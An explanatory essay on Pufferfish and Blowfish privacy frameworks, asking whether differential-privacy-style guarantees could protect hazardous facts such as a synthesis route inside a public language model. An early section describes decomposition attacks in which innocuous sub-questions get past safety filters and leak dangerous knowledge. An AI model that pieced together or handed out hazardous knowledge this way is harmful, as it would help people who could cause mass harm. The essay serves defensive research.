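# Pufferfish, Blowfish and the protection of hazardous facts as named secrets

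## Differential privacy and hazardous facts

Pufferfish and Blowfish are mathematical frameworks for data privacy. Both generalise differential privacy, the field's leading formal definition, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a dataset. In both frameworks, the designer specifies which statements are secret, and the guarantee covers those statements. Their inventors had census tables, medical records and business data in mind. A *hazardous fact*, by contrast, is a piece of technical knowledge, such as a working synthesis route for a weapon, whose spread could enable mass harm. It is far from obvious that the same mathematics can protect such a fact inside a language model that still answers questions from the public.

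### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a fictional process has three settings with four options each, and only one of the 64 possible routes works. Learning the right option for the first setting leaves a user with 16 candidates. Learning the second leaves four, and learning the third leaves one. No single answer contains the whole route, so a filter that checks separately whether each answer reveals the route will pass all three.

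Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, built an argument about language-model safety on this observation. The usual attacker in the safety literature tries to force a forbidden output out of a model (a jailbreak), and anyone can check the result by reading the output. Glukhov and colleagues add an *inferential adversary*, who pieces the forbidden knowledge together from permitted outputs. They measure this adversary's success by how much more confident the adversary is in the right answer after the conversation than before it. Their test used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Innocuous sub-questions, put to a model behind a safety filter, leaked more by this measure than a standard jailbreaking method did in all four comparisons, three of them statistically significant, and the filter raised fewer flags. Answering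 multiple-choice questions is far from building a working weapon, so these results don't measure real-world danger, but knowledge can evidently get past a filter even when most of the messages aren't flagged.

The problem is still current. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats harm in a single message and harm spread over many requests as separate threats. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an adversary sends queries, receives only ordinary, benign text, and then guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question about information the deployed model holds.

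A system could keep the whole conversation on file and refuse any answer that, combined with earlier ones, would reveal the hazardous fact. Database researchers call this query auditing, and *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives two reasons for not relying on it. A refusal can itself reveal information, and checking whether a new answer would reveal the secret can be computationally infeasible. If the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure that can do it. The queries an auditor has to catch can also look innocent. For example, one query counts the people in a medical database who have the sickle cell trait, and another counts the people with the trait who are not named X. Each count covers many people, but the difference between them reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. An auditor of chatbot conversations starts from a worse position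 than an auditor of databases, because plain English is about as rich a query language as there is.

A designer would therefore prefer a guarantee that caps how much someone can learn from all the answers together and does not depend on spotting the dangerous combination.

### The definition

Differential privacy provides such a cap for personal data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset, and counts large technology companies and the US Census Bureau among those that have deployed it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic setting, in which a trusted server holds sensitive data, computes the true answer to a query, and adds random noise from a carefully chosen distribution before it replies.

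The definition needs a little vocabulary. A *record* is one row of the dataset and normally holds one person's data. Two datasets are *neighbours* if they differ in a single record. (Some authors add or remove the record, others change its content.) A *mechanism* is the procedure, possibly randomised, that turns the protected data into an output; for a language model, the output is an answer. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

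Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

D and D′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025) stress in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* that the definition assumes nothing about how the data arose or what the adversary knows.

The leakage parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make any output at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1 the limit is about 2.72 times. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can change an adversary's odds between two neighbouring datasets by at most the same factor.

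Randomised response, an early mechanism that survey researchers devised for questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, illustrates the definition. In its simplest form, each respondent tells the truth with probability p and gives the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" then has probability p if the truth is yes and 1 − p if the truth is no, so the ratio to control is p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to e^ε gives p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1, that is 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. Dwork and Roth present a version with two coin flips in which the answer given is true three times in four, so the ratio is 3 and ε is ln 3, about 1.1.

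Suppose the interviewer initially thinks a certain respondent has a 10 percent chance of having done the thing asked about, or odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, a "yes" changes the odds to 2.72 to 9 and raises the probability to 23 percent, which is a real increase but far from proof. Suppose the same question is then put to 1,000 people, of whom 300 did it. About 408 of them should say yes (0.73 of the 300 who did it and 0.27 of the 700 who didn't), and anyone who knows the 0.73 can work back from 408 to a true share of 30 percent, usually to within a few points. Differential privacy is designed to allow this kind of estimate about a population while leaving doubt about what any individual did, and the problem with hazardous facts starts with the same feature.

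A useful mechanism must be randomized, at least if its guarantee is to hold whatever the adversary already knows. Dwork and Roth sketch the argument for a deterministic mechanism that gives different answers on two datasets. If one dataset is changed into the other a record at a time, the answer must change at some step. An adversary who knows every other record, and the two possible values of the record changed at that step, can tell from the answer which value is correct.

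### A leakage budget

Anyone who wants to cap what a question-answering system leaks will find two properties of this definition attractive.

Differential privacy is preserved under *post-processing*, which means any further computation on an output that does not touch the protected data again. Post-processing cannot raise ε. If an adversary applies a function f to the output, the result falls in a set S exactly when the original output belongs to the set that f sends into S, and the inequality already covers that set. The bound therefore still holds if an adversary translates the answers, decodes them, gives them to a more capable model or thinks about them for a year.

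The other is *composition*, the way leakage adds up when an adversary sees several outputs. In differential privacy the epsilons add, so the designer can work out the total in advance. If the survey respondent answers the same question twice with fresh randomness at ε = 1, two "yes" answers multiply the odds by e², about 7.4; ten would multiply them by roughly 22,000.

Together these properties make a leakage budget possible. The designer fixes a total ε, subtracts each answer's ε from it, and stops answering when none is left. A total of 1 allows twenty answers at 0.05 each. Dwork (2011) writes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, and that research can only postpone this.

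Earlier privacy schemes had no such accounting. Their designers stripped names and other identifiers from a dataset and hoped that the rest was safe. But researchers identified people by combining fields that were innocuous on their own. They found the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymised" medical data by matching it with voter rolls, and found Netflix customers by comparing their film ratings with a public film site. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) precisely defines resistance to arbitrary side information and shows that several relaxed forms of differential privacy provide it. Glukhov and colleagues think that safety work on language models is now where privacy research was before it adopted such accounting. Filters remove answers that look dangerous, just as the old schemes removed names, but don't measure what the remaining answers reveal in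 combination. The parallel is good for the accounting itself but much weaker for what the accounting is supposed to protect.

### Why a general truth passes through

In the field's standard example, from Dwork, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise as a result. The finding would have harmed her just as much if she had never taken part, because it does not depend on her record. (It may also help her, if she joins a programme to stop smoking.) None of this counts as a leak under differential privacy, which limits the harm that comes from Mary's presence in the dataset but does not restrict the study's conclusions.

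Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, formalize the parable. Their adversary starts with any beliefs about the dataset and updates them by Bayes' rule on seeing an output. They compare the adversary's updated beliefs when the mechanism used Alice's record with its updated beliefs when the mechanism used a blank default instead. Under ε-differential privacy the two differ by at most e^ε − 1, where the difference is the largest gap in the probability they assign to any event. At ε = 0.1 that is about 0.105. The theorem does not limit how much the study changes the adversary's beliefs. An insurer that had never connected smoking with lung disease learns a great deal about Alice whether or not the mechanism used her record.

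No mechanism can also limit that distance for every possible adversary and still be informative. Dwork and Roth imagine an adversary who believes that everyone has two left feet. Any accurate statistics on feet will change this person's beliefs about every individual in the population. Encryption can meet the stricter standard because the recipient and the eavesdropper are different people. In data analysis, as with a chatbot, the person who asks the questions is also the possible adversary, so withholding everything from the adversary would also withhold everything from the analyst or user.

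Privacy researchers regard this permissiveness as correct. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which concerns the 2020 US census, objects to before-and-after comparisons because they count learning generalisable knowledge as a privacy violation. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and their co-signatories defend the census on the same ground. They describe predicting a person's ethnicity from name and neighbourhood as science, because it applies a statistical relationship.

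This is persuasive for census data, but a synthesis route is also a general truth, like the link between smoking and cancer, because it works or fails whether or not any particular laboratory wrote it down. Suppose a dataset holds one report from each of 40 laboratories, and all 40 name the same working route out of 64 candidates. A mechanism publishes the number of reports for each candidate, with noise. Adding one report changes one count by one, so noise from the Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with scale 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1, a bound in Dwork and Roth's book puts all 64 noisy counts within about 7.2 of the true counts with probability at least 95 percent. The noisy count for the working route is then above 32, and every other count is below 8. Anyone who reads the counts can identify the route, even though the mechanism still satisfies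 differential privacy for each laboratory.

Differential privacy gives some protection to a fact that appears in very few records. If a single training document contains the route, and the developer trains the model with a small ε per document, the model's outputs are almost as likely as they would have been without that document. This protection weakens quickly as more documents contain the route. For k documents, the probability of an output can differ by a factor of up to e^(kε), which is about 485 million at ε = 1 and k = 20. Hiding the one document that spells out the route also fails to protect it if a competent reader could derive it from ordinary published chemistry.

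Hehir and colleagues cite a distinction that Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, draws between "your secrets" and "secrets about you". Differential privacy protects your secrets, which others can learn only if you share information about them. It gives no general guarantee for secrets about you, which include anything sensitive that concerns you, however someone finds it out. A hazardous fact belongs to neither group because it is not about anyone.

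### From records to named secrets

A designer might keep the definition of differential privacy but change which datasets count as neighbours. Dwork and Roth point out that in a social network one can protect a single friendship or a person together with all their friendships, and that these choices give guarantees of very different strength. Similarly, two datasets might count as neighbours when route 17 works in one and route 42 works in the other. But if a different route worked, many documents would read differently, and the designer would have to specify which ones and how. The designer would then be naming the statements that must stay indistinguishable and describing how the rest of the data varies with them, which is more or less what Pufferfish requires.

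Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *Pufferfish* has a subject-matter expert, who need not be an expert in privacy, list the secrets and the assumptions about the data. The secrets need not belong to a person. One example is the statement that a company's query volume lies between one and five million, and the same form would allow a hazardous fact such as "route 17 is the one that works".

The framework also judges an output by how much it changes an adversary's odds. In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues trace this approach to an old ideal, that nobody should be able to determine a sensitive value more accurately with the output than without it. They reject the ideal as unreasonably strong because it would forbid learning that smoking causes cancer. That is a serious objection for medical statistics, but for a synthesis route the ideal is close to what the designer wants, which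 is to keep a general truth from an adversary no matter whose data would have revealed it. However, the designer must state what the adversary might believe beforehand, which the definition of differential privacy does not require.

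## How Pufferfish protects a named secret

*A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2012) introduced Pufferfish, a template for privacy definitions. An expert on the data specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that should be hard to tell apart, and the beliefs an adversary might hold. Each set of choices produces a different definition. The 2012 version was a database conference paper, and a longer journal version with full proofs followed in 2014.

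### What the expert supplies

A *secret* is a statement about the protected data, such as "route 17 is the one that works", that an adversary should not be able to confirm or rule out. Kifer and Machanavajjhala advise the expert to list a statement if harm could come from people learning that it is true or learning that it is false. The list can include false statements, because adversaries will have opinions about those too.

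The expert then specifies *discriminative pairs*, which are pairs of mutually exclusive secrets that the adversary must not be able to tell apart. Neither secret has to be true, so "route 17 works" and "route 42 works" make a valid pair even if the answer is route 5.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that replacing each pair of secrets with pairs of datasets, as in differential privacy, often makes the requirement far too strong. The mechanism would have to hide the difference between any dataset that fits one secret and any dataset that fits the other. Suppose the secrets are "Bob is in the table" and "Bob is not in the table". One table might contain Bob and no cancer patients, and another might omit Bob and contain 10,000 cancer patients. A mechanism that made these two tables indistinguishable could not give a useful estimate of the number of cancer patients.

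Finally, the expert supplies the *set of priors*, written Θ, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala call data evolution scenarios. A *prior*, θ, is a probability distribution over all possible datasets that represents what one adversary believes before seeing any output, including any side information. One prior might give every patient the same chance of cancer, while another gives a known smoker a higher chance than a known non-smoker. A prior also expresses links between facts, such as what laboratory reports would probably contain if route 17 worked. The guarantee covers only adversaries whose priors are in Θ. Some restriction of this kind is necessary for the output to be informative.

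### The definition

A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if the following two inequalities hold for every possible output ω, every discriminative pair (s₁, s₂), and every prior θ in Θ that gives both secrets a non-zero probability:

P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ)

P(M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ)

The condition on non-zero probability is needed partly because the probability of an output "given s₁" is undefined if s₁ is impossible. It also makes practical sense, since an adversary who has already ruled out route 42 has nothing left to learn about the choice between routes 17 and 42.

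The inequalities look like those of differential privacy, but the probabilities in them are different. In differential privacy only the mechanism is random. In Pufferfish the dataset is random as well, because the adversary doesn't know it. For each possible dataset D, one multiplies the chance that the mechanism outputs ω by the chance that the adversary would give to D if the secret were true, and then adds up the results:

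P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ) = Σ P(M(D) = ω) × P(Data = D | s₁, θ), summed over all D.

Suppose the protected data is one laboratory's record of a single trial, which either succeeded or failed. An adversary thinks the trial had a 60 percent chance of success if route 17 works and a 40 percent chance if route 42 works. A mechanism that publishes the result satisfies the definition for this adversary with e^ε = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or an ε of about 0.41. The mechanism adds no noise, so the protection comes from the adversary's uncertainty about the trial.

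A better-informed adversary might put the two chances at 90 and 10 percent, which gives the same mechanism a ratio of 9 and an ε of about 2.2. If the mechanism instead publishes the true result with probability 0.75 and the opposite result otherwise, this adversary expects a reported success with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 under route 17, and 0.3 under route 42. The ratio falls to 2.33 and ε to about 0.85. If Θ contains both adversaries, the designer must use the larger ε, so each well-informed adversary in Θ can make the requirement harder to meet.

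### From the inequalities to the odds

The guarantee on the adversary's odds follows from Bayes' rule. After seeing the output ω, an adversary with prior θ gives s₁ the probability

P(s₁ | ω, θ) = P(ω | s₁, θ) × P(s₁ | θ) / P(ω | θ).

The same formula holds for s₂. Dividing one by the other cancels the term P(ω | θ), which leaves

P(s₁ | ω, θ) / P(s₂ | ω, θ) = [P(ω | s₁, θ) / P(ω | s₂, θ)] × [P(s₁ | θ) / P(s₂ | θ)].

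The left side is the adversary's odds after seeing the output, and the last bracket is the odds before seeing it. The definition keeps the remaining bracket between e^−ε and e^ε, so the output can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε. The converse also holds, so this limit on the change in odds is equivalent to the definition.

If an adversary gives s₁ a 10 percent chance and s₂ the other 90 percent, the odds are 1 to 9. At ε = 0.5 the factor is e^0.5, about 1.65, so the odds can rise to at most 1.65 to 9 (a probability of about 15.5 percent) and fall to no less than 0.61 to 9 (about 6.3 percent).

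Hehir and colleagues prove that the guarantee is also equivalent to a limit on statistical tests. Suppose an adversary uses the output to decide between s₁ and s₂, and wrongly chooses s₂ at most 5 percent of the time when s₁ is true. At ε = 0.5, the adversary can correctly choose s₂ at most 8.2 percent of the time when s₂ is true, which is only slightly better than ignoring the output and choosing s₂ at random 5 percent of the time.

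### Choosing the pairs

Because the limit applies to the odds within each pair, an expert can protect one aspect of a fact and leave another unprotected. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, a table records at most one disease per person. The expert pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but does not pair "Bob is healthy" with "Bob is not healthy". A mechanism may then reveal that Bob is ill, but not which illness he has.

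Pufferfish can permit a large change in an adversary's beliefs. Suppose an adversary thinks that Bob is healthy with probability 97 percent, has cancer with probability 2 percent, and has AIDS with probability 1 percent. The mechanism truthfully reports that he is ill. The probability of cancer rises from 2 percent to 67 percent, but the odds of cancer against AIDS are still 2 to 1, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with no leakage for this pair. A small ε is therefore reassuring only if the expert has paired the right statements. A designer who pairs only some of the rival routes could allow answers that rule out all the others.

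Pairs can also set the precision of the protection. Suppose an employer wants to publish the total of its salaries without letting anyone infer an individual's salary to within $1,000. Differential privacy doesn't help if salaries have no upper limit, because one record could then change the total by any amount. Pufferfish pairs statements about neighbouring ranges, each $2,000 wide, such as "Bob earns between $50,000 and $52,000" and "Bob earns between $52,000 and $54,000". Salaries in neighbouring ranges differ by at most $4,000. If Θ contains the priors that treat salaries as independent, Laplace noise with scale 4,000/ε is enough, which is $8,000 at ε = 0.5. With 10,000 employees, the noise shifts the mean salary by less than a dollar on average. However, an adversary may still find out roughly what Bob earns.

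### Secrets that belong to no individual

Kifer and Machanavajjhala extend the same method to business secrets. In their example, a shipping company wants to publish data from its vehicles, which might help people study traffic and energy use, but does not want to disclose how many vehicles it owns or how its routes are distributed geographically. These are *aggregate* secrets, meaning properties of the dataset as a whole.

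The company must first decide how precisely it needs to protect a total. Suppose its n records are independent draws from one distribution. An outsider with a large dataset from the same distribution can estimate the average record, and from that the company's total, with an error proportional to √n. The company may accept a release that lets no one infer the total more precisely than this. For a tolerance δ on the order of √n, the expert then pairs "the total is within δ of x" with "the total is between δ and 2δ away from x" for every possible value x.

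If the company publishes only a noisy count of its vehicles, Laplace noise with scale 3δ/ε is enough, because two fleet sizes that fit opposite halves of a pair differ by at most 3δ. With a tolerance δ of 50 vehicles and ε = 0.5, the scale is 300, and the published figure for a fleet of 10,000 is off by about 3 percent on average. Kifer and Machanavajjhala leave algorithms for aggregate secrets in general to future work and remark that even informal methods for business data are rare.

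The fleet size is the paper's closest example to a hazardous fact, but it is a number, and noise can turn it into a nearby number that is still useful to the public and much less useful to a competitor. There is no obvious equivalent for a synthesis route. The argument for the tolerance is also awkward for hazardous facts, because it bases the level of protection on what an outsider could work out from independent data. If an outsider could work out a synthesis route exactly from published research, the same argument would justify giving it no protection.

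### Differential privacy as a special case

Kifer and Machanavajjhala use the framework to work out when differential privacy limits what an adversary can infer about a person. For every person and every value t, they pair a statement such as "Alice is in the data and her record has value t" with "Alice is not in the data". Θ contains every prior in which people enter the dataset independently and their records have independent values, with probabilities that may differ from person to person. For these choices, they prove that ε-Pufferfish privacy and ε-differential privacy are the same requirement (their Theorem 6.1).

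The proof first shows that any mechanism satisfying the Pufferfish definition is differentially private. For an adversary who is certain about everything except whether Alice took part, only two datasets are possible. They differ in one record, and the Pufferfish inequality for them is exactly the inequality of differential privacy. The proof then shows that any differentially private mechanism satisfies the Pufferfish definition under independence. Everyone else's records then have the same distribution whether or not Alice is in the data. Removing her record from each possible dataset changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so the average over the datasets also changes by at most that factor.

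The second direction fails when records are correlated, because Alice's presence then changes what the other records are likely to contain. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that if Θ includes any prior outside the independent family, some ε-differentially private mechanism changes the odds by a factor of more than e^ε (Theorem 6.2).

When people's data are correlated, a differentially private release can reveal much more about one person than ε suggests. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (Yang-Zhao and Ng, 2024) describes a highly contagious flu in a close-knit community, where almost certainly either everyone or nobody is infected. Suppose a health agency samples 20 people, including Alice, and publishes the number infected with Laplace noise of scale 2. This satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.5. But the true count is almost certainly 0 or 20, so an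 adversary who guesses "everyone" whenever the published number is above 10 will be wrong about once in 300 times. A published count of 20 multiplies the odds that Alice has the flu by e^10, about 22,000, rather than by at most 1.65, as ε = 0.5 might suggest. Yang-Zhao and Ng use Pufferfish to specify that differential privacy in such populations protects whether Alice was in the sample, though her infection status may still be easy to infer.

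The 2012 paper's abstract describes differential privacy as assuming that records are independent. Hehir and colleagues hold that the definition makes no such assumption, and they prove a result that reconciles the two positions. If each secret is a complete dataset, and the pairs consist of neighbouring datasets, then differential privacy is equivalent to Pufferfish with every possible prior in Θ. An adversary can never easily tell two neighbouring datasets apart, however the data arose. The independence assumption enters only when someone wants to protect a statement about one person or one link in a network. In the flu example, the guarantee applies to a pair of datasets, one in which all 20 people are ill and one in which only Alice is well, and an adversary who understands the disease knows that the second hardly ever occurs.

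For networks, Hehir and colleagues also quantify how much correlation between links weakens the protection. Suppose that learning whether one link exists changes the probability of any arrangement of the other links by a factor of at most e^α. A mechanism that satisfies differential privacy for single links at ε then protects each link in the Pufferfish sense at ε + α, so weak correlations reduce the protection only slightly. In their example of an insect hive, however, cooperation between the two queens determines how often all the other insects cooperate, and α grows without limit as the hive gets larger.

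Hazardous facts are closer to the hive. The 40 laboratories in the earlier example all name whichever route works, so their reports are perfectly correlated. If route 42 worked instead of route 17, one count would fall by 40 and another would rise by 40. Noise of scale 1 gives ε = 1 for each laboratory, but for the pair "route 17 works" and "route 42 works" the ratio can reach e^80. Differential privacy permits this leak, but the Pufferfish definition accounts for it. Reducing the ratio to e with the same kind of mechanism would require noise of scale 80, twice the largest count, which would make the published counts nearly useless.

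### Guaranteed properties and bad definitions

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that every definition in the framework satisfies two axioms, for any choice of secrets, pairs and priors. One axiom, post-processing, means that further analysis of an answer adds no leakage, as in differential privacy. A chemistry textbook, however, adds information about the secret, so the guarantee accounts for combining it with the answer only if the priors do.

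The other axiom is *convexity*. If two mechanisms satisfy the definition, choosing between them by a coin toss satisfies it too, because each output's probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two mechanisms, and averaging preserves the inequalities. Many older anonymisation schemes violate one or both axioms. Neither axiom covers the combined leakage of several answers. In differential privacy, the leakage bounds for separate answers can be added together, but this is not always true in Pufferfish.

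A privacy definition can satisfy the axioms and still not be sensible. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that an expert can write a bad definition by specifying only one prior or by omitting priors that a reasonable adversary might hold. A definition with only one prior gives little protection against anyone who holds a different one. They add that a publisher who is sure enough of the distribution behind the data to specify only one prior might as well release that distribution instead of the data.

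*Hedging privacy* is a compromise for a publisher who has a favoured prior but might be wrong. Each prior in Θ mixes an arbitrary distribution with a small share, perhaps one part in a thousand, of the publisher's own. If an adversary's beliefs fit the data at least as well as the publisher's, those beliefs keep almost all of their weight in the mixture, so the guarantee still protects against that adversary. It gives up protection against adversaries whose beliefs fit much worse, on the ground that their inferences would be implausible. In return, the publisher can sometimes release an exact count and certify that it is exact.

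A privacy scheme can fail if its designers overlook a reasonable adversary, as an attack that Kifer published in 2009 shows. An anonymised table puts Bob, a smoker, in a group with one non-smoker and discloses that exactly one of them has cancer. From the rest of the table, an analyst estimates that 5 percent of smokers and 1 percent of non-smokers have cancer. The probability that Bob is the patient is then 0.05 × 0.99 / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.95), or about 84 percent. The disclosure has multiplied the odds that Bob has cancer roughly a hundredfold. A Pufferfish definition resists the attack if Θ contains all the distributions the analyst considers possible, because a release then cannot change the odds by more than a factor of e^ε under any of them.

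The analyst may still learn which of those distributions fits the data best, and so how strongly smoking is linked to cancer. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, like Dwork, do not count this as a breach. For hazardous facts, this exception could make the guarantee worthless. Suppose a designer wrote 64 priors, each giving probability 1 to a different route. No prior would give two routes a non-zero probability, so the inequalities would never apply, and a mechanism that announced the working route would satisfy the definition. The designer therefore has to include adversaries who are unsure which route works.

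### Leakage on average

The general definition is hard to work with, so later researchers have looked for more manageable versions. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, split each secret into a private part and a public part. In their example, a company publishes each department's average salary for 2023 and wants to hide whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. The average salaries for 2022 are already public. The mechanism must hide the private fact even from someone who knows the public one.

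They then measure leakage by *mutual information*, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. If g is the private part of the data, w the public part and M the output, their condition is

I(g; M | w) ≤ ε

for every prior in Θ and every private part that the designer has matched with a public part. This version also satisfies the post-processing and convexity axioms. It lets a designer set the noise by how much the true answer varies across plausible datasets, which can be small even where one extreme record could change the answer without limit.

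Nuradha and Goldfeld prove that, in this setting, ordinary ε-Pufferfish privacy implies their version with a leakage of at most the smaller of ε and ε²/2. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 0.125 in natural units, or about 0.18 bits. The reverse does not hold in general. Identifying one of 64 equally likely routes takes 6 bits, so a mechanism that reveals the complete route 3 percent of the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks 0.18 bits on average and meets the limit. Ordinary Pufferfish rules this mechanism out at any ε, because the output "route 17" has a positive probability if route 17 works and zero probability if it doesn't. The difference is serious for a hazardous fact because a single complete answer could be enough to build a weapon, while a limit on the average may be acceptable when each leak does limited harm.

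## Blowfish and controlled query evaluation

A Pufferfish designer has to write each adversary's beliefs as a probability distribution over all possible datasets, which is hard to do with any confidence. In Blowfish and controlled query evaluation, the designer instead lists facts the adversary already knows, without assigning probabilities. Blowfish keeps the random noise and the leakage parameter ε of differential privacy. Controlled query evaluation, which comes from an older tradition in database security, uses neither and relies on logical deduction to decide when a system should answer truthfully, refuse or lie.

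### A policy in three parts

He, Machanavajjhala and Ding (2013), in *Blowfish Privacy*, define a *policy* with three parts. The *domain* is the list of values that one record can take. The *policy graph* is a drawing of the secrets, with a point for each value and an edge between any two values that must stay hard to tell apart. The *public constraints* are statements about the data that everyone knows, and they rule out some datasets. (He and colleagues call the drawing a "discriminative secret graph" and use "policy graph" for something else, but later papers call the drawing the policy graph.)

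Each edge stands for one discriminative pair per person, so an edge between "cancer" and "AIDS" protects both Bob and Alice. The paper covers only secrets about a single record. A hazardous fact could take this form if the database held one record whose value was the working route.

Without public constraints, two datasets are neighbours when they differ in one record and an edge joins that record's two values. A mechanism satisfies (ε, P)-Blowfish privacy for a policy P if it meets the differential privacy inequality for every pair of neighbours under P.

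### Four kinds of graph

In the *full* graph, an edge joins every pair of values. Blowfish is then the same as differential privacy for a dataset whose size is public.

The *attribute* graph joins two values if they differ in only one attribute. If records contain smoking status and diagnosis, an edge joins "smoker, healthy" to "smoker, ill", but no edge joins "smoker, healthy" to "non-smoker, ill". A path of two edges connects those last two values, and it still limits how well an adversary can tell them apart.

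A *distance-threshold* graph joins values that are close together, such as salaries no more than $5,000 apart. It serves much the same purpose as the neighbouring salary ranges in Pufferfish.

A *partitioned* graph divides the domain into blocks and joins values only within a block. Xi He and colleagues suggest it for locations, where a person might not mind revealing which cell of a coarse map they are in but wants to hide their position within it.

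Values without a direct edge still get some protection if a path connects them. Each step along the path can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, so for two values d steps apart the limit is e^(εd). Salaries $50,000 apart are ten steps apart in the threshold graph above. At ε = 0.5, an output can change the odds between neighbouring salaries by a factor of at most 1.65, but it can change the odds between salaries ten steps apart by as much as e^5, about 148. No path connects values in different blocks of a partitioned graph, so an adversary may learn with certainty which block contains the true value.

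This loosening affects how easily an adversary can guess a value. Edwards, Rubinstein and colleagues (2020), in *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy*, bound the adversary's chance of guessing the data in a single attempt. If the graph of possible datasets is connected and the two furthest apart are d steps from each other, a Blowfish mechanism can multiply that chance by at most e^(εd). Take one record with 16 equally likely salary bands and ε = 0.1. With the full graph, the chance of a correct guess can rise from 6.25 percent to at most 6.9 percent. With a graph that joins only adjacent bands, the two ends are 15 steps apart and the limit is 28 percent. A designer who removes edges without changing ε therefore weakens the guarantee for the fact as a whole.

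### How a policy saves noise

Weaker protection allows more accurate answers. The *policy-specific sensitivity* of a query is the most that its true answer can differ between two neighbouring datasets. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of this sensitivity divided by ε is enough for Blowfish privacy. If salaries range from zero to $200,000, the full graph gives their total a sensitivity of $200,000 and, at ε = 0.5, a noise scale of $400,000. The $5,000 threshold reduces the scale to $10,000.

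With a partitioned policy, the mechanism can publish the exact number of records in each block. A protected change moves a record from one value to another in the same block, so the block totals are identical in neighbouring datasets. Their sensitivity is therefore zero, and they need no noise. For example, a company could publish exact customer counts for each city under a policy that hides only where each customer lives within the city. This is acceptable only if revealing a customer's city is harmless.

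Some queries benefit much more than others from a Blowfish policy. One that benefits greatly is a table that gives the number of people at or below each possible amount. If one person's amount changes from the lowest to the highest, almost every entry changes by one. In a dataset that He and colleagues use, with 4,357 possible amounts, the sensitivity under the full graph is 4,356. If edges join only adjacent amounts, the sensitivity is 1, and the mechanism can count the people in any range with an expected squared error of at most 4/ε², however many amounts there are. A plain histogram, which counts the records with each value, gains nothing from most policies, because any change of value lowers one count and raises another, so the sensitivity stays at 2.

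Haney, Machanavajjhala and Ding (2014), in *Design of Policy-Aware Differentially Private Algorithms*, explain why the running totals do so well. If edges join only adjacent values, a protected change alters exactly one running total, by one. Blowfish neighbours expressed as running totals therefore look like ordinary neighbours under differential privacy, and the designer can apply any existing differentially private algorithm to the totals. They prove that a translation of this kind works for every tree (a connected graph without loops). For other graphs, it works only for some types of mechanism or only approximately.

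He and colleagues also tested their policies on k-means clustering, which groups data points around a chosen number of centres. The private version adds noise to the number of points in each group and to the sum of their coordinates. One of the three datasets contained the locations of 193,563 tweets from the western United States, an area about 2,222 by 1,442 kilometres. A 100-kilometre threshold lowers the sensitivity of the coordinate sums by a factor of about 37. Across the experiments, noise for full differential privacy made the clustering error up to 100 times that of the non-private method, while some Blowfish policies kept it below five times. The advantage was smaller for larger datasets, where noise matters less. In one test, each block contained a single point of the map grid. The clustering was then exact, but only because the graph had no edges and the policy therefore protected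 nothing in the data.

More recent work suggests that a sparse graph may not reduce the required noise at all. In *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis*, Hu, Babu and Milani (2026) study programs that generate artificial tables resembling a private one. Each private record votes for the most similar artificial record, and the program adds noise to the vote totals and keeps the artificial records with the most votes for the next round. A protected change, however small, either leaves a vote where it was or moves the whole vote to another artificial record. In every round that Hu and colleagues checked, some protected change moved a vote, so the policy needed as much noise as differential privacy.

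Their remedy is to split each vote among the candidates according to distance. The sensitivity is then at most √2 × tanh(r/2τ), where r is the longest protected change and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the vote spreads. This is 5 percent of the maximum when r is a tenth of τ, and 96 percent when r is four times τ. Split votes reduced the error at strict settings of ε, but the advantage disappeared between ε = 0.16 and ε = 0.46, because spreading the votes also makes good and bad candidates harder to tell apart. Split votes help very little when the secret is a flat category, in which no value is closer to one value than to another. The choice among rival synthesis routes may well be such a category, in which case Blowfish's largest gains, which come from numbers and maps, would not apply.

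### When public facts cancel the noise

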